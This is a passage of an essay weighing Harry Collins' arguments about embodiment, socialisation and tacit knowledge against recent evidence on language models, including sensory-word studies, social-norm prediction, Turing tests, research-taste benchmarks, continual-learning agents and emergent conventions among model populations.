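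In 2008 Collins summed up the dispute by saying that he stressed embedding in a society, while Dreyfus stressed having a body and said little about embedding. This is slightly unfair, because Dreyfus' 1992 introduction discusses at some length how people know what gift to give and when. For example, handing back an identical present straight away is an insult, and people brought up in the practice know this without needing a rule. But Dreyfus and Collins did differ about whether having a body or being embedded in a society was more basic. In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment*, Collins (2016) called an embodied but unsocialised human actor "unimaginable", but thought a socialised agent without a body was well worth imagining.

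### What Collins changed in 2020

Collins had held that a person could learn any community's language by spending enough time with its members. He reconsidered this while thinking about heptapods, the seven-limbed aliens in the film *Arrival*. If heptapods communicated by signals that a human brain could not decode, a visitor might stay with them for decades and learn none of their language.

He then saw that the same reasoning applied to pets. Many cats and dogs grow up in human families, in conditions much like a baby's, and none has learned to talk. People have also raised chimpanzees and tried to teach them signs, with very limited success. These animals had plenty of human company, so Collins concluded that they have the wrong kind of brain. Human brains probably evolved together with speech, upright walking, thumbs, cooking and a rich social life. The talking lion cub was "fanciful"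 because lions' bodies had never led to the evolution of a brain that could learn to talk.

This changes what Madeleine's case shows. She could do very little with her body, but she had inherited a brain that evolved in human bodies, and a computer inherits no such brain. Collins, who had sided with Lenat, now called that support "over-hasty". He pointed out that if Madeleine proved that bodies don't matter for language, somebody could argue in the same way that a dog brought up in a family ought to become fluent.

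Collins now separated three senses of "body". The individual body is a particular person's body, with whatever it can and can't do. He still thinks that a speaker's individual body can be very unusual without preventing fluency. The species body is the typical body of a species. It shapes the species' language and, through evolution, its brains. A speaker needs the right kind of brain, and the only known way to get one is to grow it in a body of that species. If engineers built a machine that did what a human brain does, Collins would expect it to learn a language by immersion in talk, whatever its body was like.

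Selinger had argued for the generalised body, which consists of senses, feelings of up and down and of front and back, movement, the pull of gravity and a bond with others. Collins leaves open whether a computer would need one. Lions, dogs and people all have generalised bodies, so the idea doesn't explain why only people talk. Collins complains that its defenders have never said how much of such a body someone could lose and still learn a language. They also haven't said whether a machine's sensors would count as senses.

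| | Madeleine | A family dog | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual body that can do most human practices | No | No | No |
| Brain that evolved in human bodies | Yes | No | No |
| Generalised body | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fluent in a human language | Yes | No | Yes |

Madeleine and the dog fit Collins' revised view, but the language model does not. In 2020 he wrote that deep learning was promising but "not there yet". Dogs' failure to learn English shows that a good upbringing can't make up for the wrong brain, but not that the right kind of learning system has to resemble a brain that evolved in a body. Collins had presented that requirement only as a possibility.

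Evolution may still explain why people can learn a language from so few words. A child has heard perhaps a hundred million words by her early teens, while developers train large models on trillions. Human brains seem to start with some advantage that models make up for by training on far more text.

### Sensory words without senses

A language model trained only on text has never seen red or touched silk, but it has learned from the writing of people who have. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) think, in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, that such models can help show how much of a concept comes from language. This is hard to tell in sighted people, because most have both seen things like lemons and heard people talk about them.

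Blind people are the obvious comparison. Children who are blind from birth start using colour words and verbs such as "look" and "see" early and appropriately, as *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) recounts, and their grammar develops on the same schedule as sighted children's. Their deficits are narrow and occur where no other sense can replace sight. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults also give nearly identical ratings of similarity in meaning for words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse".

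Blind and sighted people may still draw on different knowledge when they use the same words. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind people's brains respond differently to "rainbow" than to either "freedom", which is abstract, or "rain", which they can hear and feel. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes evidence that blind and sighted people share a knowledge of colour that comes from language, and that sighted people also have sensory knowledge of it. They may also search memory differently. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) discusses earlier research in which sighted people searched for concrete and abstract concepts in different ways, while blind people's searches for the two were more alike.

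Language also leaves some things out. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment in which blind people had much more difficulty than sighted people in sorting animals by colour. This may be partly because sighted people seldom mention that an elephant is grey when their listeners can see it. The same omission limits what a language model can learn, and the model also lacks the touch and hearing through which blind people learn other things about animals.

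Even so, text contains a surprising amount of information about the senses. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* notes that researchers have recovered colours' positions in colour space from the inner workings of models trained on language. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how 21 models and people understand abstract concepts, asked for ratings on named dimensions, including sensory, bodily and social ones. The strongest models came close to the human ceiling, roughly the best score that the variation in people's own ratings allows.

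These results fit Collins's view well. The models have neither the individual body nor the generalised body, and no human ancestry, yet the language of people with bodies has been enough for them to recover much of what those people know about colour and touch. Their knowledge also resembles what blind people learn from talk. The models' success would be hard to explain if language could not convey an understanding of practices to someone who has never engaged in them.

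Dreyfus' supporters can point to the models' worst results. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) starts from evidence that models match people on features that have little to do with the body but lag well behind on sensory experience and action. When the models in *The Grounding Gap* had to list a concept's properties without being given a dimension, their answers correlated with people's at about 0.38 at most, against a human ceiling of 0.97. They could recover sensory and bodily associations that somebody named, but were much less likely than people to produce them unprompted. This looks like the problem of the jockey's mother, where a fact is available but it is hard to notice that it matters. The AI agents that needed a one-sentence hint to choose the next laboratory experiment had a similar difficulty.

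However, the gap could just reflect different ways of answering the question. A model trained to give helpful answers may list properties as a dictionary would, while people may mention whatever comes to mind. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) examines whether sensory cues help text-only models, and warns that finding a weak sensory representation doesn't rule out a better one. If a few words of instruction or some further training closed most of the gap, it would be hard to attribute the gap to the lack of a body.

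*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* found that models trained on images as well as text did no better than matching text-only models at telling sensory contrasts apart, and sometimes did worse. Collins could say that the text already contained most of what the pictures had to offer. Dreyfus could point to his 1972 argument that an image on a screen lacks the "horizons" of the same scene in life, such as a person's sense that a house has a back as well as a front. But the best score, 72%, came from BERT, a small text-only model from 2018, and a test on which it beats much newer models is probably a poor guide to what those models understand.

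Psychologists study whether people mentally re-create sights and movements when they understand words. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* sets out the three possibilities they distinguish. Such re-creation might be necessary for understanding, useful but not necessary, or neither. Language models make it very hard to argue that fluent talk about what bodies do requires a body, so Dreyfus' second premise fails if understanding is the ability to talk and judge well. He could still say that understanding a chair means more than that. Collins prefers to define understanding by the imitation game, though he accepts that talk probably can't give anyone the experience of childbirth or torture.

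*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) directly compares being told about a way of seeing with receiving the images themselves. The researchers asked models that can process images to put 15 coloured caps in order of hue, as in a standard test of colour vision. Colour-blind people make characteristic mistakes that depend on whether they have trouble with red, green or blue. Without instructions, the leading models ordered the caps like people with normal vision. When told in words that they had a particular type of colour blindness, they reproduced only part of the textbook pattern. When the researchers instead altered the colours to match what each type of colour-blind person sees, the models made the right kind of mistake in 54 to 59 of 60 trials.

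The result shows that a short description is a poor substitute for the altered colours, but it is weak evidence against Collins. He never claimed that talk enables people to do practical work, and sorting caps is closer to doing than to talking. One sentence about a missing type of cone in the eye is also not equivalent to years spent among colour-blind people. The experiment compared the models' results with those of 39 colour-blind people, but not with those of colour-sighted people trying to sort the caps as if they were colour-blind, who might do just as badly as the models.

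## How far language models have acquired collective knowledge

Language models can produce sensible text about colour without any experience of seeing it, because people have written so much about it. People have also written a great deal about what is rude, generous or embarrassing, but they settle many such matters in unrecorded conversations and keep changing their minds. A model may therefore reflect one group's standards well and another's badly, which is roughly what researchers have found.

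### Everyday norms

The most widely shared standards seem to be the easiest for models. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Pontus Strimling and colleagues asked models to predict how appropriate people would find 555 everyday scenarios. They measured how far each model's and each person's ratings were from the average human ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer than any of the people. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of people and GPT-5 better than 97.8%.

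The comparison favored the models, because the people gave their own opinions while the models predicted the average opinion. For example, if passengers rate singing on a bus at 3 out of 10 on average, a woman who loves singing may give it 7 even though she knows most of the others would disagree. Even so, a model could hardly get so close to the average on hundreds of scenarios without having picked up much of what nearly everyone in a society learns, which Collins puts at the top of his fractal model. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so a second model would be a poor check on the first.

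Models have done less well with societies that people write about less in English. In *NormAd*, Abhinav Rao and colleagues (2024) gave models about 2,600 short descriptions of behaviour, based on etiquette in 75 countries, and asked whether the behaviour was acceptable. Even when given the relevant norm, the best models were right less than 82% of the time, compared with over 95% for people. The models also adapted better to English-speaking cultures than to those of the Global South. These scores are probably out of date, but newer models also learn from text that covers some societies much more fully than others.

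### Passing as a person

In 2008 Collins predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test until someone found a way to embed it in social life. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that GPT-4.5 had passed a Turing test. Their judges, undergraduates and paid online participants, typed messages to a person and a program for five minutes and then decided which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time.

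The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that instruction, judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time. Collins could fairly say that people helped the machine. But the instruction only described a character, and the model had to produce what such a person would say to each judge.

Whether the result refutes Collins depends on what "well-designed" means. In his imitation games, the judge is a member of the group the pretender claims to belong to, and can ask about things its members take for granted. Jones and Bergen's judges had only a few minutes, and the program only had to pass as someone who chats online. A harder test might have a model claim to be a midwife and let midwives question it for an hour.

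Gravitational-wave physicists were judging Collins' own answers long before chatbots became fluent, so he did not raise his standard in response to them. But most people would fail the midwives' test too. Failing it would show that a model lacked midwives' knowledge, but not whether it understood ordinary social life.

### What physicists do not write down

Collins and Thorne chose a group whose standards are much harder to find in writing. In a 2014 study, Collins had sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the usual practice of sending detectors' laser beams through a vacuum and argued that such detectors could not detect the waves. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists called it "professionally done", with clear figures and mostly well-explained equations, but none of them intended to study it further.

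Most of their reasons had little to do with the equations. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had achieved little in science, and they had never seen anything similar by him. The journal's authors kept citing one another. Something in the style seemed wrong, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity, which physicists regard as a long outdated cause. Collins added that their training had taught them where to look and what to ignore, a reason nobody had mentioned.

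Collins and Thorne argue that physicists develop this judgement mainly by talking to each other in small groups, and that language models have no access to those conversations. A model might still give little weight to such a paper because few others resemble it, but a model that judged papers this way would also dismiss every new idea. The physicists knew of that risk, and one volunteered that he might be missing "an unknown Einstein". Because Joe Weber had earned their respect, they had earlier considered his claim that metal-bar detectors were vastly more sensitive than anyone believed.

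A model that can search the internet could check several of the physicists' reasons by looking up the author's record and counting how often the journal's authors cite each other. Deciding how much self-citation is too much would be harder, and Collins and Thorne joke that their own article, which cites Collins many times, might not pass. The physicists' ignorance of the author is harder still for a model to reproduce. A physicist who has never heard of someone in her field can infer that he is probably unimportant, because her colleagues would otherwise have mentioned him. The training data of a model trained on much of the internet may include the journal, the author and all his critics, so the model needs some other sign that nobody talks about him.

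Collins and Thorne don't report testing this argument about what models can't hear by asking any model to judge the paper. They did ask a panel of models the more familiar question of whether vaccines cause autism. Every model answered no, and most mentioned that the 1998 study behind the idea had been discredited. Scientists have discussed that question in print for decades, so the models had plenty of text to learn from. Collins and Thorne plan to keep asking it to see whether the answers change if American politicians sponsor a lot of new writing on the subject.

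### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also altered the Monty Hall problem to make a question that nobody had written about. In the original, there is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show her a goat and offers to let her switch to B. She should accept, because the chance that the car is behind A is still 1/3, which leaves a 2/3 chance that it is behind B.

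In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching doors, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later it gave the right answer. Collins and Thorne suspect that by then people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the mistake by hand.

In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 20 models about a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 advised the contestant to switch from A to B. Several mentioned the apocalypse, but only to say that the logic was the same. Collins and Thorne then asked people, and all ten whose answers they kept considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car. A contestant who wants a goat is better off staying with A than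 switching to B, because the chance of a goat is 2/3 behind A and 1/3 behind B. One person sensibly wanted to switch to C, where a goat was already in view.

Fourteen people replied, but Collins and Thorne discarded four answers. Two gave no reasons, and the other two focused on disputing the original solution. One of the unexplained answers was "No don't change", which is right for somebody who wants a goat. Even if all four count as failures, 10 of 14 people thought of the goat's value and none of the 20 models did, a gap too large to attribute to the small number of people.

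A more serious problem is that Collins and Thorne explained the ordinary puzzle and its solution to the people before asking them the same question with an apocalypse added. Anyone who hears the two in that order will suspect that the apocalypse matters, and the models got no such hint. The models also came from only ten companies, which train on much of the same text, so 20 matching answers are weaker evidence than 20 independent answers would be.

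The models did get the probabilities right, whereas two of the ten people thought the remaining doors now had equal chances. The usefulness of goats is also well known, and any of the models could probably have listed what a survivor might do with one. They didn't mention it, perhaps because they interpreted "the Monty Hall game" to mean that the car was the prize. That reading isn't absurd, but a thoughtful answer would have mentioned the alternative.

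Collins and Thorne describe another failure, which they call overshadowing, that may explain the result. People have written so much about a standard question that a model gives the standard answer even when the question has changed. Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that somebody had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked for the probability that the cat was alive a day later. It answered 50%, as if this were Erwin Schrödinger's famous thought experiment. When asked how a farmer and a single goat could cross a river in a boat that holds both, it had the farmer make several trips, as the old puzzle with a wolf and a cabbage requires. Collins and Thorne accept that their own puzzle could be another example. If it is, a new situation without a famous original would be a fairer test of whether models know what people value.

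The models in the experiment are also old. Collins and Thorne expected later models to answer differently within a year or two, because their article would become part of the training data. A correct answer from a current model would therefore be weak evidence that it had reasoned about goats, since it might have learned the answer from the article. A useful rerun would need another unpublished puzzle, preferably given to people without a lesson beforehand.

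By June 2026 Collins and his co-workers had collected 13 kinds of failure, which they attribute mainly to where models get their information. Three are failures of reflexivity, which involves judging whether you know enough about a subject before making a claim about it. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Collins may have encountered poor reflexivity earlier, when he asked ChatGPT who he was and it confidently listed six of his books. One apparently didn't exist, and two were other people's books with altered titles. Collins and his co-workers give an example of each of the 13 kinds, which shows that these failures can happen but not how often. Some of the failures may also disappear, as the glass-door mistake did.

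### Whether models improve only when people write more

Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to get cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer". People solve a problem and write about it, and models then absorb the solution. Elsewhere they allow that better designs and training also help. The stronger claim, that human progress is the only cause, is easier to test because it implies that models will fail when asked a kind of question that nobody has discussed in writing.

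Collins himself found a counterexample. After ChatGPT had learned to deal with glass doors, he gave it a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, although it is very unlikely that anyone had already published this variation. Collins and Thorne admit they don't know how ChatGPT did it.

A larger test, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games in which a player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, had expected models to keep needing far more moves than people, even in games the models could solve. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra was at least as efficient as people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

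Mathematics provides the clearest evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Mathematicians had been writing about the conjecture for more than twenty years without proving it, so a model could not have found the proof in their papers. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Developers now train models partly by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which can produce methods nobody has written down, as it did in chess.

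Models might also have learned from work that people wrote down but did not publish. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent a year on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow when OpenAI told Buckmaster that one of its models had solved a version of it. *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread begun in 2024, reports his concern that OpenAI might have trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into its coding tool. OpenAI denies having seen their work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If Buckmaster were right, the solution would fit Collins and Thorne's account quite well. Explaining the Unique Games proof the same way would require another unpublished draft, and Moshkovitz, who knew the field well, regarded the construction as new.

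So the claim that models improve only because people write more is wrong. Collins and Thorne have a better defence in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on methods and assumptions that newcomers have absorbed the agreement by the end of a doctorate. In such a field, and their example is molecular biology, progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines that win at games with fixed rules shouldn't contribute. Subjects such as Covid lockdowns are at the other extreme, because the right policy depends partly on what people will put up with.

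Mathematics, like hypernormal science, has settled standards, which seem to explain how machines can succeed at it without collective knowledge. Proof-checking software can verify each step of a proof without any information about what mathematicians think of it, so a model can learn what counts as a valid proof without belonging to their community. But settled standards don't make the work routine. Collins and Thorne describe hypernormal work as limited by time and resources, "not by the need for creativity", and that description doesn't fit a completely new construction.

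People had also chosen the problem. Many researchers had come to believe that the Unique Games Conjecture deserved decades of effort, a judgment no proof checker could have confirmed. A model that shared their sense of which questions are worth asking would have acquired some of their collective knowledge.

### Judging research

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models have that sense in AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs.

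The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with the scores of the two researchers who had discussed the same proposals separately, and the two sets of judgments agreed an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferences on 60% of the pairs, and no other model did clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance.

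Many of Fable 5's errors came from pairs of proposals that answered the same question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although they had been told not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

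The table shows how often a preference matched those of the other pair of researchers, before and after discussion, for proposals that answered the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and discussion didn't change that. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher was strongly confident after a discussion, and fewer than a fifth of the preferences were held with that confidence. This gives some support to Collins, since conversation seems to have helped the confident researchers reach judgements that others shared. But it also suggests that the researchers had no common standard for a model to learn on most of the proposals.

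In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 couldn't search the internet. Several models debating a proposal might do better, though Collins would presumably doubt that they could replace researchers who know the field from taking part in it.

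Newer models haven't closed the gap. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The below-chance score may be partly bad luck, given the small number of pairs. The model may also have consistently chosen based on something researchers don't value, such as a direct answer to the question. Either way, the great improvement in mathematics during 2026 did not carry over to this test.

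*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how closely models' research proposals match what whole research communities go on to publish. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, which the benchmark compared with the same communities' 2026 papers. The models picked the right tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers chose. The test is partly unfair, because many researchers who published in 2026 had already settled on their approach by 2025 and discussed it with colleagues, while the models could read only the published literature. Collins and Thorne describe this same disadvantage of not having access to researchers' conversations.

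A proposal that differs from everyone else's might still be better. To check this, *IdeaTaste* had experts review proposals and published papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the models' proposals closest to the papers on presentation and furthest below them on likelihood of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. The experts may share their communities' prejudices, but their reviews make it less likely that the models had found good ideas that everyone else had missed.

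Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem and success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception, and gave them public tests for each. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the results. So some of what people call research taste doesn't require belonging to a research community. Models seem weakest at choosing a direction when only other researchers can judge whether the choice was good.

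A similar weakness may appear in ordinary work, where users seldom say everything they want. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at filling routine gaps in instructions, and at asking questions when the answers would change the result. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model's successor solves extremely hard problems but still struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, though he adds that most feedback on the successor has been negative.

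Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of the models lead its general index of AI capabilities. Plain errors could account for some of the shortfall, and some may come from expectations that Epoch's staff share and would not think to put in a prompt.

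## Whether a machine could become a member of a society

A new employee at Epoch would probably learn what her colleagues expect within a few months, by sitting in meetings and seeing which of her drafts they sent back. Whether a machine could do the same depends on what counts as socialisation, which Collins has described in two ways. In 1998 he defined "socialness" as the capacity to become fluent in the ways of one or more cultures, which leaves open how the fluency develops. In 2024 he described how people become fluent, and argued that language models miss the first part of that process.

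### Family, school and specialist group

Collins divides a human upbringing into three stages. At home, a small child learns to speak her native language and picks up moral ideas. At school, she learns to write and first encounters technical concepts. In higher education or an apprenticeship, she learns the language and skills of a specialist group.

Collins thinks the family stage matters because families are small and consistent. Parents always call a rattle a rattle. If they called it a dummy one day and a dog the next, the child would never learn to name anything. He speculates that the child would also fail to learn that some statements are true and others false. He sees research groups as similar to families, since their members trust each other, mostly meet face to face, and make no progress unless each honestly reports what they observed.

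A language model starts most of the way through the school stage, with written language, and is trained on text from every group on the internet at once. Developers correct it afterwards, which Collins calls "retrospective socialisation". For example, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of snippets of text to a firm in Kenya, whose workers labelled the toxic ones. Collins finds it interesting that OpenAI could assume Kenyans and Americans would agree on what was toxic, which suggests that people in many societies learn these standards early. Adults correct children too, but Collins thinks children already have a sense of truth for the corrections to build on.

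Collins doesn't attribute the models' faults to a lack of consciousness. He thinks a newborn who could miraculously read, but whose only contact was with the internet, would also fail to form a stable picture of the world.

This argument looks weaker than it did in 2024. Models have not grown up in families, yet they predict what people think of everyday conduct better than nearly any individual does. Text evidently contains much of what families teach, perhaps because its writers had families. The first stage might still matter for honesty, because someone can know exactly what other people think of lying and still lie, as a confidence trickster does.

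Collins accepts that a machine could have something like an early upbringing. It would have to understand speech and recognise objects at least as well as a physically disabled child does. He thinks future technology could make both possible. People would then have to raise the machine in a family, as researchers once tried to do with chimpanzees, though he considers computers more promising candidates.

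Collins doesn't think more exposure is always better, and writes that "a better socialisation is a narrowly restricted socialisation". Collins and Thorne say that feeding models a continual supply of human conversation would be "a dangerous development". Groups of experts control who joins their discussions, but nobody would screen the speakers for a model that listened to everyone, and developers could not correct so much material afterwards.

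Collins and Thorne also imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did for 45 years. They think it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, as he does. Having read the textbooks, the model would be better prepared than Collins, but it would not have spent years as a student among physicists. They add that researchers could do experiments on models that would be unethical on children. For instance, they could train a model on inconsistent names for rattles and dummies and see whether it later had trouble with truth.

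### What members can do

Members of a group can usually predict what the others will accept, and they keep up as the group's ways change. They also influence those changes, because what they do becomes part of what the group does. People tend to acquire these abilities together, so there is little reason to separate them when discussing a child or an apprentice, but a machine might have some of them and not others.

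An interpreter could work at a trade union's meetings for ten years without belonging to the union. She has to know which phrases an official would find insulting, and she has to notice when the younger delegates stop saying "comrade", or her translations will start to sound odd. She can do her job very well even though she has no vote and the delegates would think she had made a mistake if she began addressing them as "neighbours".

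So acting competently requires prediction from the start and soon requires keeping up with changing standards, but it seldom requires a say in them. The exceptions are acts that work only if others accept a person's right to perform them, such as voting or vouching for a newcomer. Lowney's baker, who changes what people on her street consider good bread, is a harder case. Her customers don't have to grant her any special right, but they do have to buy her bread. A machine could influence a standard in this way too.

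Collins judges AI by whether it could be a "social prosthesis", a machine that takes a person's place in society without anyone noticing the difference. Such a machine would have a say in that society for as long as nobody noticed, so whether it had a say would depend on what people believed about it as well as on what it could do.

### Keeping up at work

Collins thought a great advantage of language models over expert systems was that they could keep learning as society changed. So he was surprised that ChatGPT's training had stopped in 2021 and that it retained nothing from a conversation once it ended. Many developers now leave the trained model unchanged and add software that saves lessons from one task and retrieves them for the model during later ones.

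In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this method on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. They work for the company that makes the note-keeping software. The agent had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. It tried every task four times, and after each conversation it could write down one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". With notes based only on whether it had succeeded, one model did 1.6 times as well as without notes. When it could also see the right actions after a failure, it did 2.6 times as well. Models also benefited from another model's notes.

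These are real gains, but the agent was repeating the same tasks, and anyone does better on a question after seeing the answer. The notes resemble the rules in an expert system and could go out of date in the same way, although the machine wrote them itself. Tablan and colleagues told the agent never to contradict or weaken a verified rule. That makes sense while a bank's policies stay the same, as they did in the test, but workers in a real office also have to find out when a rule no longer applies. The software does discard old notes and reconcile conflicting ones, but a test with fixed policies shows little about how well it does so.

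*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same role. In one task, an engineer lists the bug fixes missing from an old chip design, then uses the list to adapt the fixes, satisfy a security reviewer and warn customers. Later assignments can depend on a user's preferences or professional conventions that came up earlier.

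The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks. But a failed assignment ended the task, and the remaining assignments also counted as failures. By these figures, the system passed 286 of the 378 assignments it reached, or about 76%. To pass an assignment, it had to meet every criterion, of which there were about 27. Feedback and a second attempt raised a typical system's score by only 5.3 percentage points.

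The professionals gave each criterion a single correct outcome. This makes the marking fair, but it means the benchmark can test little that depends on colleagues' opinions, such as whether a report is too blunt for a nervous client. The benchmark therefore provides better evidence about remembering and reusing information than about adjusting to a group.

Notes can also fail to help. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), agents did simulated office work, received feedback, and did similar work on a second day. One reported score on easy tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.50. Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which agents that condensed their memories lost 60% of the facts in them and, without warning, dropped rules about how to behave.

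All these systems learned mainly from explicit feedback. Colleagues can be too tactful to correct a newcomer openly, so the newcomer often has to learn from a pause or from not being invited to the next meeting. An agent that works through files and messages may never encounter such signs. Recording more of office life would help, but the agent would still have to recognise that a pause meant something.

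### Conventions that machines make themselves

Machines might also develop conventions of their own. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. The researchers repeatedly paired two copies at random, and each copy chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last five games, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger population.

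The agents rarely matched at first. Then one letter became dominant, and with three of the four models tested, the whole population was using it by round 15. Populations of 200 also agreed on a letter.

Some letters won more often than others, even when agents showed no preference in their first game. In a test with only two letters, M and Q, an agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this pushed the whole population towards M, and testing an agent with no history would not have revealed them.

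A stubborn minority of agents could overturn a convention by always playing a different letter. In a run that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes as an illustration, six such agents in a population of 24 converted the rest in 162 games, or 13 or 14 per agent. Experiments with people have also found a threshold of about a quarter. The agents had no reason to prefer one letter to another. Critics of relativity have repeated their case for decades without converting physicists, who have reasons for their views and control who joins the discussion. This contrast gives some support to Collins and Thorne's worry about exposing models to everybody's talk.

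Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that the agents were just repeating social science from their training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game in which players should stick with a choice that works. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models' answers assumed only one partner. If agents had rigidly kept their first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. Agents repeating a known result also shouldn't have given way to a minority.

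The reply is persuasive about the population's behaviour, even if each agent's training data described such games. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that people also learn from social science, and that economics students are more likely than others to reach the predicted outcome in coordination games. The objection is also weaker against *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), whose agents developed a language by interacting. Groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 reached similar levels of agreement, although the larger groups took longer.

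A winning letter resembles collective knowledge in some ways. It belongs to the population, newcomers can learn it by playing, and anyone who keeps using last month's letter will be wrong. But it isn't tacit, because an observer can state the whole convention as "choose M". Collins' examples, such as how close to walk to a stranger, have more exceptions than anyone could list. Some experiments come closer to these examples. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that developed metanorms through conversation, which are norms about how to treat those who don't punish rule-breakers. Applying them may take judgement.

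The naming game also fits Turner's view that people can behave alike without sharing any hidden knowledge, since the agents had different histories and still chose the same letter. However, the agents were copies of one model, so they may share more than any human group does.

People are well placed to interpret such conventions because researchers can record every game, inspect each agent's memory and rerun the whole history, which no sociologist can do with a village. But even a complete record may be hard to understand. Flint Ashery and colleagues could trace the bias to particular histories when there were two letters, but more letters produced too many possible histories to follow. If agents developed customs as subtle as human manners, Collins would presumably expect that an outsider could learn them only by taking part.

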